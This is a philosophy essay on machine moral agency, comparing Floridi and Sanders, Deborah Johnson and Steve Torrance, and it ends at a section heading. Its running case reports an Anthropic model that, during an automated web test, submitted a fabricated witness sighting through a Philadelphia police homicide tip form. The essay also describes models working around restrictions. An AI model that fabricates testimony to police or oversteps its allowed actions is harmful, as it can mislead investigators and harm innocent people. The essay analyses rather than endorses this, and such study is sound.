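# Can machines be moral agents? The views of Floridi and Sanders, Deborah Johnson and Steve Torrance

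## The question and where it came from

A moral agent is something whose actions are open to moral judgment. Healthy adults are the usual example. Few philosophers would include infants, cats or thunderstorms, though all of these can do harm. Science fiction writers have long asked whether a machine could be a moral agent. In philosophy, a few papers on blaming computers appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, but a sustained debate began only after 2000, when researchers started planning for programs that would make decisions affecting people without a human approving each one.

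Three answers published between 2004 and 2008 are still the reference points in that debate. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, a philosopher and a computer scientist then working at Oxford, gave one. Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, gave another, and Steve Torrance, a British philosopher interested in machine consciousness, gave the third. None of them had a system like the one in the following case to consider, so the case is a fair test of what they wrote.

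### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, sent a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information about open homicide cases. The tip described a fictitious sighting and read like a message from a member of the public.

The incident became public on October 9 through Anthropic's report on its Claude models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). ABC News quoted the main passages on the tip in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit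 forms.

One of the random pages was about a killing and had a tip form, which the model filled in. It wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reports, from Anthropic's account, that the page contained no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have got in touch.

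The tip went to spam, never reached investigators, and went unnoticed for ten weeks. Anthropic found it on September 28 during an internal review. According to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company then shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. The department said it learned of the incident on October 7, while Anthropic gave the date as October 8. The department called the delay unacceptable.

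Bot Mutiny quoted Anthropic as saying that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis. It attributed most of the behaviours in its report to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted its definition, which is that the model works around a restriction when it ought to stop. That label fits the Philadelphia case badly, since no restriction kept the model from using the form. In Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Sarah Fraser argued that the example-content explanation describes what the model meant to do but doesn't change what the form received.

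Who did wrong? Perhaps the model did, since it composed a false statement about a murder and sent it to the police. Anthropic may also have done wrong, at several points. It trained the model, wrote instructions with a gap in them, ran the test on live websites and waited at least nine days to report what it had found. Here one company both made and operated the model. When a business builds a product on another company's model, the maker and the operator are different, and blame is harder to assign. Or perhaps nobody did wrong in sending the tip, and it was the kind of accident that any new technology brings.

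The parties' wording does not settle the question. Anthropic listed the case among sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". That sounds like a failure to meet a standard, but people also say that a smoke alarm went off when it should not have, and they don't blame the alarm. The police spoke of the seriousness of an AI system passing off fabrication as a witness's knowledge, but they addressed their demands to the company. Fortune quoted their statement that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The police response can be read as judging both the machine's act and its makers' responsibility. Much of the disagreement between Floridi and Sanders, Johnson and Torrance is about whether it makes sense to combine those judgments.

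### Agents, patients and blame

An artificial agent is a human-made system, such as a program, a robot or an organisation, that acts on its surroundings. Haiku was one that night because it read a page, filled in fields and left a record in a police database. We can't draw any moral conclusion from this, since a thermostat also acts on its surroundings.

To call something a moral agent is to make the stronger claim that its actions are open to moral judgment, and the three views differ on what more this requires. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and that therefore matters morally for its own sake. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A being is morally responsible for an action if it can deserve praise or blame for it. People who swear at a printer are blaming it in a loose sense, but hardly anyone believes on reflection that the printer deserves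 blame.

With these terms in hand it is possible to pull apart three questions that writers on the subject often run together:

- Can what a machine does be morally good or evil?
- Can a machine deserve blame for what it does?
- Can anyone wrong a machine, for instance by deleting it?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. If a four-year-old dials the emergency number and reports a fire that does not exist, that is a bad event, and somebody may die if it delays an ambulance crew. Few people would blame the child as they would an adult, yet anyone who hit the child for it would wrong the child. When a company dumps waste in a river, the dumping is wrong, and many people think that the company itself deserves blame, as well as its managers. But they need not think that the company has feelings or that dissolving it would be cruel.

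Earthquakes kill people, but calling an earthquake evil is now a figure of speech. If a false tip from a language model is literally evil, the model must have something that the earthquake lacks. The natural suggestion is a mind with beliefs and intentions. Anyone who thinks that a mindless system can do evil has to name something else, as Floridi and Sanders tried to do.

### How agents and patients might relate

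Floridi and Sanders opened their 2004 paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, by comparing two classes. Class A contains everything that can in principle be a source of moral action, and class P contains everything that can in principle receive it. If neither class is empty, the two can stand in five relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Floridi and Sanders's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = P | Every agent is a patient, and every patient is an agent | The "standard" position, which they find in Kant and much Christian ethics |
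| A is a proper subset of P | Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents | The "non-standard" position, which makes room for animals |
| P is a proper subset of A | Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients | Unpromising |
| A and P partly overlap | Some beings are both, some are only agents, some are only patients | Unpromising |
| A and P have no member in common | Nothing is both | Unrealistic |

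Floridi and Sanders discarded the "unpromising" pair because each requires a pure agent, something that acts morally but can never itself be treated rightly or wrongly. They compared such an agent to Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is not affected by it, and thought ethics had little use for one. This leaves the standard and non-standard positions. They observed that non-standard thinkers had spent decades enlarging P to include animals and then ecosystems, while leaving A mostly unchanged.

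On both of the surviving positions, every moral agent is also a moral patient. If Haiku belongs to A, it also belongs to P, so anyone who says the model did evil in Philadelphia must also say that people could wrong it. Many people would accept the first claim but find the second absurd. They need A and P to overlap only partly, with human adults in both classes, cats only in P and certain machines only in A.

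The argument against pure agents does not really apply to machines that act but do not matter for their own sake. Aristotle's God is a pure agent because nothing can affect him, whereas people can easily affect a language model by retraining it or switching it off. It is unclear whether doing so wrongs the model, but a machine that could not be wronged would not be supernatural. Floridi and Sanders could pass over this possibility because Floridi's wider ethical theory grants at least a minimal moral worth to everything that exists, including machines. Readers who do not share that theory have reason to take seriously the view that the classes of moral agents and moral patients only partly overlap.

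### A field that wanted to build ethical machines

The phrase "artificial moral agent" came into use a few years before these distinctions, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In that paper, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued that robots with enough autonomy to be useful would also have enough to do harm, so their designers would have to build moral standards into them. They saw two obstacles, because philosophers disagree about which standards are correct and about what it takes to be a moral agent.

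One way round both was to adapt Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a "moral Turing test" based on conversation about right and wrong. Since this rewards fluent talk, they also considered a version based on conduct. A judge reads paired descriptions of actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed, and picks out the less moral of the two. The machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser had doubts about this version as well, because people do many bad things and the public may want machines to do better. The test also does not examine motive, so a follower of Kant, for whom the worth of an action lies in the reason behind it, would not accept a pass as proof of moral agency.

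By the autumn of 2005 there was enough work of this kind for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to hold a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chrisellen Armen organised it. Torrance presented an early version of his ideas there, and the organisers showed two programs. They named the first, Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Its user entered how intense, how long and how likely each person's pleasure or displeasure would be under each possible action. The program multiplied the three figures for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The organisers named the second program, W.D., after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, and that none of them always overrides the rest.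 W.D. scored each action against those duties.

The question of blame doesn't arise for the program Jeremy, because it is only an ethical calculator, and a person reads its answer and decides what to do. The question becomes difficult when such a program's output goes directly to a motor or an internet connection.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four grades of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). The lowest is the ethical-impact agent, a machine whose use has moral consequences, regardless of how it works inside. His example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do; Jeremy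 is a crude approximation. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, can also justify its judgments, and people usually credit it with consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor left open whether a machine could be a full ethical agent, and advised researchers to work on explicit agents in the meantime.

The Philadelphia case is hard to place in any one of these grades. The model had a slight ethical impact. Its safeguards were written instructions, unlike those of a cash machine, whose mechanism prevents it from paying out the wrong sum. To obey a ban on submitting "anything destructive", the model would have had to work out that false testimony in a murder case counts as destructive, and that takes an explicit ethical agent.

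Moor's advice was sensible as a research plan, but it did not let the field ignore the question of agency altogether. Engineers can call a cash machine ethical without asking whether it is an agent, just as they call brakes safe without asking whether brakes care about safety. This approach works less well once a machine has to handle situations its designers did not foresee, because it may then do something that no human being chose. Nobody at Anthropic, for example, decided to send the police a false tip. If the model is only a tool, the tip was a malfunction, and any blame belongs to people. If the model is an agent, some of the moral judgment may fall on the machine, and critics will worry that this gives its makers a convenient way to avoid that judgment themselves.

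The question also bears on what machine ethics could hope to build. If moral agency is a matter of behaviour, a good enough program would have it, and something like the comparative test could show that it did. If agency requires freedom or feeling, no number of well-chosen rules will produce it, and machine ethics can deliver at most a very well-behaved tool. A team that built a machine with feelings would also have made a moral patient, with moral claims against its makers.

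Floridi and Sanders answered that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind, if its observable behaviour meets certain conditions and has morally good or evil effects. Johnson answered that computer systems are part of moral action, because people design them to do things, but are never moral agents on their own. Torrance set out the view that full moral agency requires sentience, the capacity for conscious feeling, and that sentience requires a living organism.

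## Floridi and Sanders: moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders traced the traditional approach, which is to ask whether a machine has thoughts or feelings, back to Montaigne and Descartes. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they set that question aside and called their own approach "mind-less morality". Floridi later revised the paper as a chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), which sets out the method and its examples at length.

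### Levels of abstraction

In the chapter, Floridi introduces the method with an overheard conversation. Anne says the thing has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when idle and has had only one owner. Ben says its engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole mentions the old engine's fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and each describes the features that would interest an owner, a mechanic or an insurer.

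An observable is one such feature, defined as a variable with a stated range of possible values and a statement of what it stands for in the system. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Delia, a possible buyer who attends to everything that Anne and Ben attend to, works at a lower, more concrete level than either. Floridi thinks that many disputes about definitions arise because people use different levels without noticing. On his reading, Turing avoided defining intelligence by fixing a level (typed conversation, with response times taken into account) and stating what a machine had to do at that level.

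To describe things that change, Floridi adds the idea of a transition system. The system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. An external transition involves input from the environment or output to it, and an internal one involves neither. Whether a transition appears internal or external depends on the level of abstraction. If an observer records a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself. An observer who records both sees that the car is responding to the driver's foot.

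### Three conditions, and a machine made of matchboxes

At a very coarse level an agent is anything that starts a change or produces an effect, and an earthquake is as much an agent as a person. To keep the earthquake out, Floridi and Sanders require three things of an agent:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to an interaction.
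- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules, the rules by which it passes from one state to the next.

A hospital thermostat that adjusts the heating in response to the room temperature and patient data is only interactive. It would become an agent if it could also change its state by itself and revise the criteria by which it works.

Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, illustrates the difference between changing state and changing rules. The computer scientist Donald Michie built it from matchboxes and beads and described it in 1961. It has a box for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it may have to move. The beads in a box stand for the legal moves, with a different colour for each move. On each of Menace's turns, the operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes that move. After the game, the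 operator adjusts every box used, at most five of them. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead picked from each of those boxes. After a draw, the operator puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

Suppose the box for the empty board holds four beads for each of three opening moves, so each move has a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If Menace opens in the corner and wins, the corner beads increase from four to seven and the probability of that opening rises to 7/15, or 47%. If it loses, the corner beads drop to three and the probability falls to 3/11, or 27%. After enough games with these adjustments, Menace stops losing.

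Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer watches.

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single game | The moves and result of one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | Many games, the contents of the boxes and the written instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

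One game is too short to show any learning. Over a tournament, an observer can see that Menace changes how it chooses its moves. An observer who can also see into the boxes finds that the instructions never change and that only the number of beads does. Its apparent new rule is just a different state of the beads, so at the system level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

The autonomy that the table attributes to Menace is weak. After its opening move, Menace moves only in reply to its opponent, and Floridi supports calling it autonomous by noting that its choices look random. But a system that acts only when prompted can still be unpredictable, as a tossed coin is.

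### From agent to moral agent

Floridi holds that an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and that an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such actions. Floridi and Sanders had prepared for this criterion in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001), where they argued that an action is evil because of the damage it does or tends to do to whatever receives it. They added artificial evil, meaning damage from autonomous programs, to the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

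The chapter applies the criterion to a hospital where a security camera records two agents, H and W. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their procedures based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. Floridi argues that a reader who can't tell which is the machine at this level should agree that machines can be moral agents.

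By itself the example proves little. The camera would also show no difference between a doctor who gives a fatal dose by mistake and one who commits murder, and that difference matters a great deal. Floridi can answer that it matters for blame, but that both doctors are the source of a death. So the example works only if being the source of an evil can be separated from deserving blame for it.

Floridi and Sanders define good and evil agents using a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a limit, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good at that level if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance, and evil if any of its actions pushes the value above it.

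In another example with invented figures, an email filter handles 1,000 messages, blocking 10 genuine ones and letting 20 junk ones through. If the threshold function is the share of messages handled wrongly, its value is 30/1,000, or 3%. The filter is then good if the tolerance is 5% but evil if it is 2%. If users mind losing a genuine message ten times as much as receiving junk, a function with that weighting gives (10 × 10 + 20)/1,000, or 12%. The filter is now evil at either tolerance, although it has handled every message the same way.

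Floridi says that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgment, and the weighting shows that their judgment goes into the function as well. The moral standard therefore comes entirely from people, as it does when an inspector passes or fails a set of brakes. Floridi also applies the method to a commercial game that runs on something like Menace. On his account, the program behaves unethically if it still loses after a fair learning period, because players would find the game too easy and it might not sell, though most people would call such a program defective.

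### Goals, intentions, freedom and blame

Critics can say that the camera in the hospital misses something that only the human being has. Floridi considers four candidates.

Floridi and Sanders do not require a moral agent to have goals. Programs can already pursue and revise goals, so adding goals to the observables would not distinguish H, the human, from W, the artificial agent. They leave goals out because they want the account to cover groups and institutions as well.

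Other critics hold that a moral agent must intend its actions and know that it is performing them. Floridi replies that outsiders cannot be sure of accessing such states in people or in machines, and that intentions become relevant only later, in judging whether an agent deserves blame. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions.

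Floridi's answer about freedom is weaker. He writes that artificial agents are free because they are non-deterministic and because they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But Menace is non-deterministic only because someone draws beads without looking, and a roulette wheel is free in that sense too. In giving the second reason, he assumes that the machine makes choices, which the critic denies. He would do better to argue, as he does about intentions, that freedom matters for blame but not for being the source of an effect.

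Floridi thinks only the objection from responsibility has real strength. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, and that nobody scolds an iPhone app. If a moral agent is by definition something that could in principle stand trial, then machines are not moral agents. Floridi rejects this definition because it reduces all moral assessment to assigning responsibility, which he calls a "juridical fallacy". He instead distinguishes moral accountability from moral responsibility. An agent is accountable for something morally good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states.

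One of Floridi's examples is a trained rescue dog that finds a missing hiker and saves her life. The search is a game to the dog, and it deserves no moral credit, but it was still the source of something good. Another example is Oedipus, who tried to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother but did both without knowing it. Floridi calls him a moral agent without responsibility, and sees the tragedy of the play in the tension between Oedipus's agency and his lack of responsibility.

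The examples make the distinction plausible, but they don't show that it applies to machines. A dog perceives and wants things, and Oedipus knew that he was killing a man, though not which man. Each has a mind but lacks one thing that blame or praise requires. Floridi comes closest to a case with no mind at all when he remarks that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than building higher river banks to prevent a flood. A river is not a moral agent on his account, so the three conditions alone must distinguish the program from the river. Critics who think that accountability itself presupposes consciousness deny that meeting those conditions is enough to make the program a moral agent.

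Floridi proposes three degrees of censure in place of punishment. People can monitor and modify a harmful program, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. He matches these with social disapproval, isolation and capital punishment for humans, and notes that anti-virus software already offers to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. He thinks censure is most useful where no single person is at fault, which can happen because teams write software, buy in components of uncertain origin and run them alongside other programs that interact with them unpredictably. He also says that the creators of artificial agents have heavy responsibilities, but he leaves their extent for other work.

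### What happens when someone reads the code

Menace stops being an agent for a spectator who looks inside the matchboxes, even though the matchboxes have not changed. One might naturally suspect that, on this account, calling something an agent only means that the observer does not know how it works.

Floridi encourages the suspicion by arguing that the tournament level suits modern software because companies hide their code from users. But if the makers of an email filter published its code, the filter would still sort messages as before, and it would be very odd if publication had ended its moral agency.

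His method allows a better defence, because someone who knows all about the beads can still choose to describe Menace by its results over many games, much as a doctor who knows the chemistry can still say that a patient has a fever. Menace's play really does improve, whether or not anyone opens the boxes. Complete knowledge might also rule out human agency, so anyone who excludes Menace because its workings are mechanical needs a reason not to exclude people. If scientists could record every state of a brain and the fixed laws that take it from one state to the next, human learning would look like a change of contents under an unchanging rule.

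Floridi denies that the choice of level for moral questions is arbitrary, since observers can rank levels by how well they serve a purpose, using criteria such as informativeness, explanatory power and fit with the data. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a critical study of this method, argues that there are no natural levels and that the one Floridi and Sanders chose for moral agency is too artificial and too simple. Floridi is right that levels can be ranked for a given purpose, just as a bus map is better than a geological map for catching a bus. However, moral inquiry has more than one purpose. A person deciding whether to switch off a bad filter can work at the user's level. To find out who should have prevented the harm, investigators need the code and its history, and at that level the filter no longer counts as an agent.

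Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, made a similar point from the perspective of computer science. They compared the user's view of a program with the designer's, and treated the program as running on a table, which is roughly a list of what it does in each situation. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see how it differs from a human being. They concluded that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Even if a program can modify its table completely, and so meets the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set, they argued that its designer retains strong moral responsibility.

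Floridi could agree with Grodzinsky and her colleagues about the self-modifying program, because making a machine accountable does not relieve anyone of responsibility. They disagree about the program with the unmodifiable table, where Grodzinsky and her colleagues let the designer's view overrule the user's. Floridi gives little reason against this except that users can't see the code.

In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) object to settling agency by choosing a level of abstraction. They argue that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind, because a new description does not change the car. This objection would be decisive if agency were an inner fact like pain. Floridi would reject that premise, because he thinks nobody can identify an agent except at some level of abstraction.

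Their stronger objection concerns evidence. Floridi sets intentional states aside partly because outsiders cannot observe them with certainty. But people never directly experience one another's pain either, and pain is still central to moral judgment. Floridi has to rely instead on his claim that intentions matter only for responsibility.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reject that claim by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. We explain an action by citing a belief or desire; for example, somebody drank a glass of milk because she believed it would quench her thirst. A hiring program may have serious effects on applicants, but on their view it only processes information and does not understand justice or harm. They say that it has a moral role but is not a moral agent, and they say the same of a device that prompts drivers to fasten their seat belts.

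This disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since the machine Floridi considers accountable also has no understanding of justice. But the two sides still disagree about whether learning makes a moral difference. Floridi thinks it is appropriate to censure a system itself if it revises its own rules, but not a simple seat-belt reminder.

### Can a model with fixed weights adapt?

Language models are hard to classify because of the adaptability condition. A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers its makers adjust during training, and these normally stay fixed while people use the released model.

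A user corrects the model early in a long conversation, and its later answers respect the correction. To an observer who follows the conversation but cannot see the weights, the model has learned from experience, so it is adaptable. A second observer can also see the weights, which are a fixed rule for turning the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. To this observer the correction has only made the text longer, and the model, like Menace with its boxes open, is not adaptable. A third observer, who watches successive versions over a year as the company retrains the model on users' reactions, will see the rule itself change.

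Floridi's chapter does not settle which description to prefer. When he defines adaptability, he says it may follow from the other two conditions if a system visibly stores its rules as part of its state. Yet when he looks inside Menace's boxes, he treats similar visibility as proof that it does not adapt. By his first remark, a model that keeps its user's instructions in the conversation might be adaptable even for an observer who sees everything.

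Recent papers differ in a similar way. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), large models meet the conditions of agency more fully than other kinds of AI, and they adapt through user feedback and continuous training. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) ranks a static language model much lower, as something that only produces text when prompted, and treats memory and adaptive learning as further thresholds. These assessments are compatible because only the first takes retraining into account.

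### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has since applied the separation of agency from mind to language models. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that these models do not think, reason or understand, and that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He argued that a sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT can because its makers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. This ability to learn is the adaptability condition from the 2004 paper, which Floridi cites for the idea of artificial agency.

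Some of Floridi's examples are out of date. He showed ChatGPT failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, the kind of riddle that current models solve easily. But he never held that the models were bound to fail. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he said that data-processing systems do extraordinary things through syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, without access to what the symbols mean.

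The moral claim has become less prominent. Floridi does not call ChatGPT accountable in the 2023 editorial, and he says humans should be "shepherds of AI systems". He also seems to have made agency a matter of degree. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports a spectrum that starts with interactivity, with more sophisticated agents adding autonomy and adaptability. The earlier account required all three. On the newer account, a model that cannot adapt could be a simpler kind of agent.

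Carrigan (2023) objected in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* that ChatGPT does not improve in a self-directed way, since firms monitor and steer the whole process at great expense. This is a serious problem for Floridi's appeal to reinforcement learning, because adaptability requires that a system's own interactions change its rules. If staff decide what a model trains on and when to release the result, it is more accurate to say that the company and its model adapt together. Floridi's theory allows for this, since he counts companies as artificial agents.

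### A verdict on the police tip

The criteria of 2004 and 2014 can be applied to the false tip in Philadelphia, though neither Floridi nor Sanders judged this case. The observer sees the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 opened and the forms it filled in, but not its weights. The model was interactive, because it read pages and sent text to a police website. It was autonomous in the thin sense, because it made up its own example tasks and no one prompted each step. Its adaptability is doubtful for the reasons already given.

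If the model was adaptable at that level, it was a moral agent. The criterion concerns what an action can cause, and a false witness report can send detectives after the wrong person, so it doesn't matter that this tip ended up in spam. The model was accountable for the tip as its source, but not responsible, and blaming it would be pointless. If people choose a threshold function that counts false reports to the police and set the tolerance at zero, a single tip makes the model evil in the same sense as the email filter. The appropriate response would be to retrain it, cut it off from live websites or withdraw it. Anthropic's steps changed the model's surroundings more than the model itself.

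If the model was not adaptable, Anthropic is the better candidate for the agent, with the model as one of its parts. In both cases, people at the company may be responsible for their own failings, since they have the intentional states that responsibility requires. Holding the model accountable would not reduce their share of the blame.

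## Deborah Johnson: part of moral action, but never an agent alone

On Floridi's account, an observer can describe Claude Haiku 4.5 by itself or as part of Anthropic, and may find a moral agent either way. Johnson thinks describing it by itself is already a mistake. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that computers are moral entities, meaning that they are part of moral action and open to moral evaluation, but that they are never moral agents on their own. In her view, Floridi and Sanders recognized that computers matter morally but wrongly separated them from people. She also disagreed with those who had concluded that, because computers are not agents, morality concerns only their users.

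### Artifacts and the people around them

Johnson starts by separating natural things from artifacts, the things people make. She admits that the line is blurred. A hunter who throws a stick at an animal has turned a natural object into a spear, and a genetically modified crop is partly natural and partly made. She keeps the distinction because without it people could not distinguish their own effects on the world from what would have happened anyway, or sensibly ask whether to slow global warming.

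She also separates an artifact from the technology it belongs to. The artifact is the physical object. The technology, or socio-technical system, includes the knowledge, practices and relationships needed to make and use it. Johnson thinks the object is more of an abstraction than the social side, though most people assume the reverse, because to see a computer as a thing on its own, one has to ignore everybody who designed it, installed it and assigned it a task.

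This is why Johnson rejects some levels of abstraction, whereas Floridi and Sanders let observers choose the level that suits their purpose. She argues that a level is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from its designers, its users and their practices. But we could also refuse to consider an employee apart from her employer, and nobody would conclude that the employee is not an agent, so Johnson needs an account of what an agent is.

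### Five conditions of action

She takes it from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks how doing something differs from merely having something happen to one. Behaviour counts as an action that people can judge morally if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
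3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computers have the last four. Changes inside a computer cause outward events, such as sounds, images and signals to other machines. These events can affect a patient, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. A critic could say that a computer's inner states are just as physical as its outputs, so calling them "internal" is arbitrary. She answers that the same is true of a person's brain and arms.

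Computers fail the first condition. Most writers argue about whether a computer could have mental states at all, but Johnson puts more weight on the intending. Suppose John believes that Mary is about to do something terrible and wants to stop her. He picks up a nearby gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires and also sees a gun, but he doesn't shoot. Johnson's explanation is that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that John's intending came from his freedom. She concedes that this is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality makes sense only because people are free in this way.

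### The landmine and the learning program

Johnson thinks that computers, although they fail the first condition, differ from earthquakes because artifacts have their own kind of intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something or directed at it. An artifact's intentionality lies in its readiness, created by its designers, to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine, for example, takes in words and returns results, although no programmer specified each result. This readiness is not a mental state, but it comes from design, whereas nobody designed a stick to turn a push into a collision.

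When a computer does something, Johnson finds three kinds of intentionality at work: the designer's, the artifact's and the user's. Her simplest case is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child playing in the field steps on it and dies. No person acts at the moment of the explosion, and the mine has to go off once the child's weight is on it. Johnson denies that the mine behaved autonomously or that the death was like one caused by a falling rock. The designer made the mine explode under enough pressure from any source, and the soldiers chose the field. None of them meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

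Her other case is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them. It reports back to the user who launched it, and it learns which approach works best on each kind of machine, so that after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson says that this does not change her analysis, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to. When it does harm, designer, program and user have "acted as one".

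The same program looks like a moral agent on Floridi and Sanders's criteria, since it interacts with other machines, works without prompting and revises its own methods. Johnson replies that it only learns as programmed. This is less convincing than her treatment of the landmine, because genes and teachers also largely determine how children learn, and children still grow up to be agents.

### From "we cannot know" to "never"

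Defenders of machine agency have argued that some programs have a kind of freedom because they are not deterministic. Johnson replies that people cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. Yet she concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents, which does not follow. If nobody can tell whether a machine has the right kind of freedom, nobody knows whether it can be an agent.

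The same ignorance applies to people, since nobody has observed another person's freedom either. Johnson says she treats the cases differently because humans and computers are embodied differently. This is a fair reason to doubt that computers are free, because each of us can reason from our own case to creatures built like us, but it does not show that everything else lacks freedom.

The premise that agency needs such freedom is also open to challenge. Tollon points out in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that it presupposes libertarianism, the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. Compatibilists think people can act freely even if earlier causes settle everything they do. They would say that if John shoots and Jack does not, something else about them must differ, such as Jack's fear of prison. Otherwise, it is hard to see why John's intention to shoot is his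 own doing and not just bad luck.

Johnson argues that even utilitarians assume freedom, because they urge people to choose the best action. But a compatibilist utilitarian agrees that people choose, and denies only that a choice must be undetermined. Compatibilism leaves open whether computers are agents, but it changes the question to whether a machine acts on its own aims or governs itself, which people can at least investigate.

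Johnson's "never" can also be read as the claim that computers cannot be independent agents because people make them. She says that however independently future computers behave, they will be products of human decisions. On this reading, her argument no longer depends on a theory of free will.

### Can a designed thing be an agent?

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä defended a version of this idea in 2016 and 2019. If a hypnotist secretly gave someone new values, most people would hesitate to blame the victim for acting on them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is similar. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, lists Johnson as a possible sympathiser and replies that design takes away autonomy only if the designer's actions are the "causal source" of what the agent does, which is roughly the earlier factor most dependably tied to the agent's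 action. If an evolutionary process shaped a machine's motives, the source might be that process and not any person. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argued that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories place much tighter limits than others on how people may design them.

Language models are hard to judge by this test because engineers don't write their answers but do choose the texts and rewards that shape them. The earlier work also raises the worry that a system trained on human text may merely defer to other people's moral judgments. Gudmunsen suggests that a system that does this may lack autonomy as a result.

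Ordinary employment is also a problem for Johnson's view. A bank clerk follows procedures that other people wrote and uses software that other people built, but if she knowingly approves a fraudulent loan, she is an agent and deserves blame. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) themselves modelled the moral agency of computers on that of people who, like the clerk, act on behalf of others. The obvious difference is that a clerk can refuse or resign, but language models now refuse some requests too. Johnson could answer that their makers trained them to do so, but the clerk's parents and teachers also trained her. To separate the two cases, Johnson has to say that the clerk has a freedom that the machine lacks, so Johnson's argument still needs the disputed premise.

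### Answering for what nobody could predict

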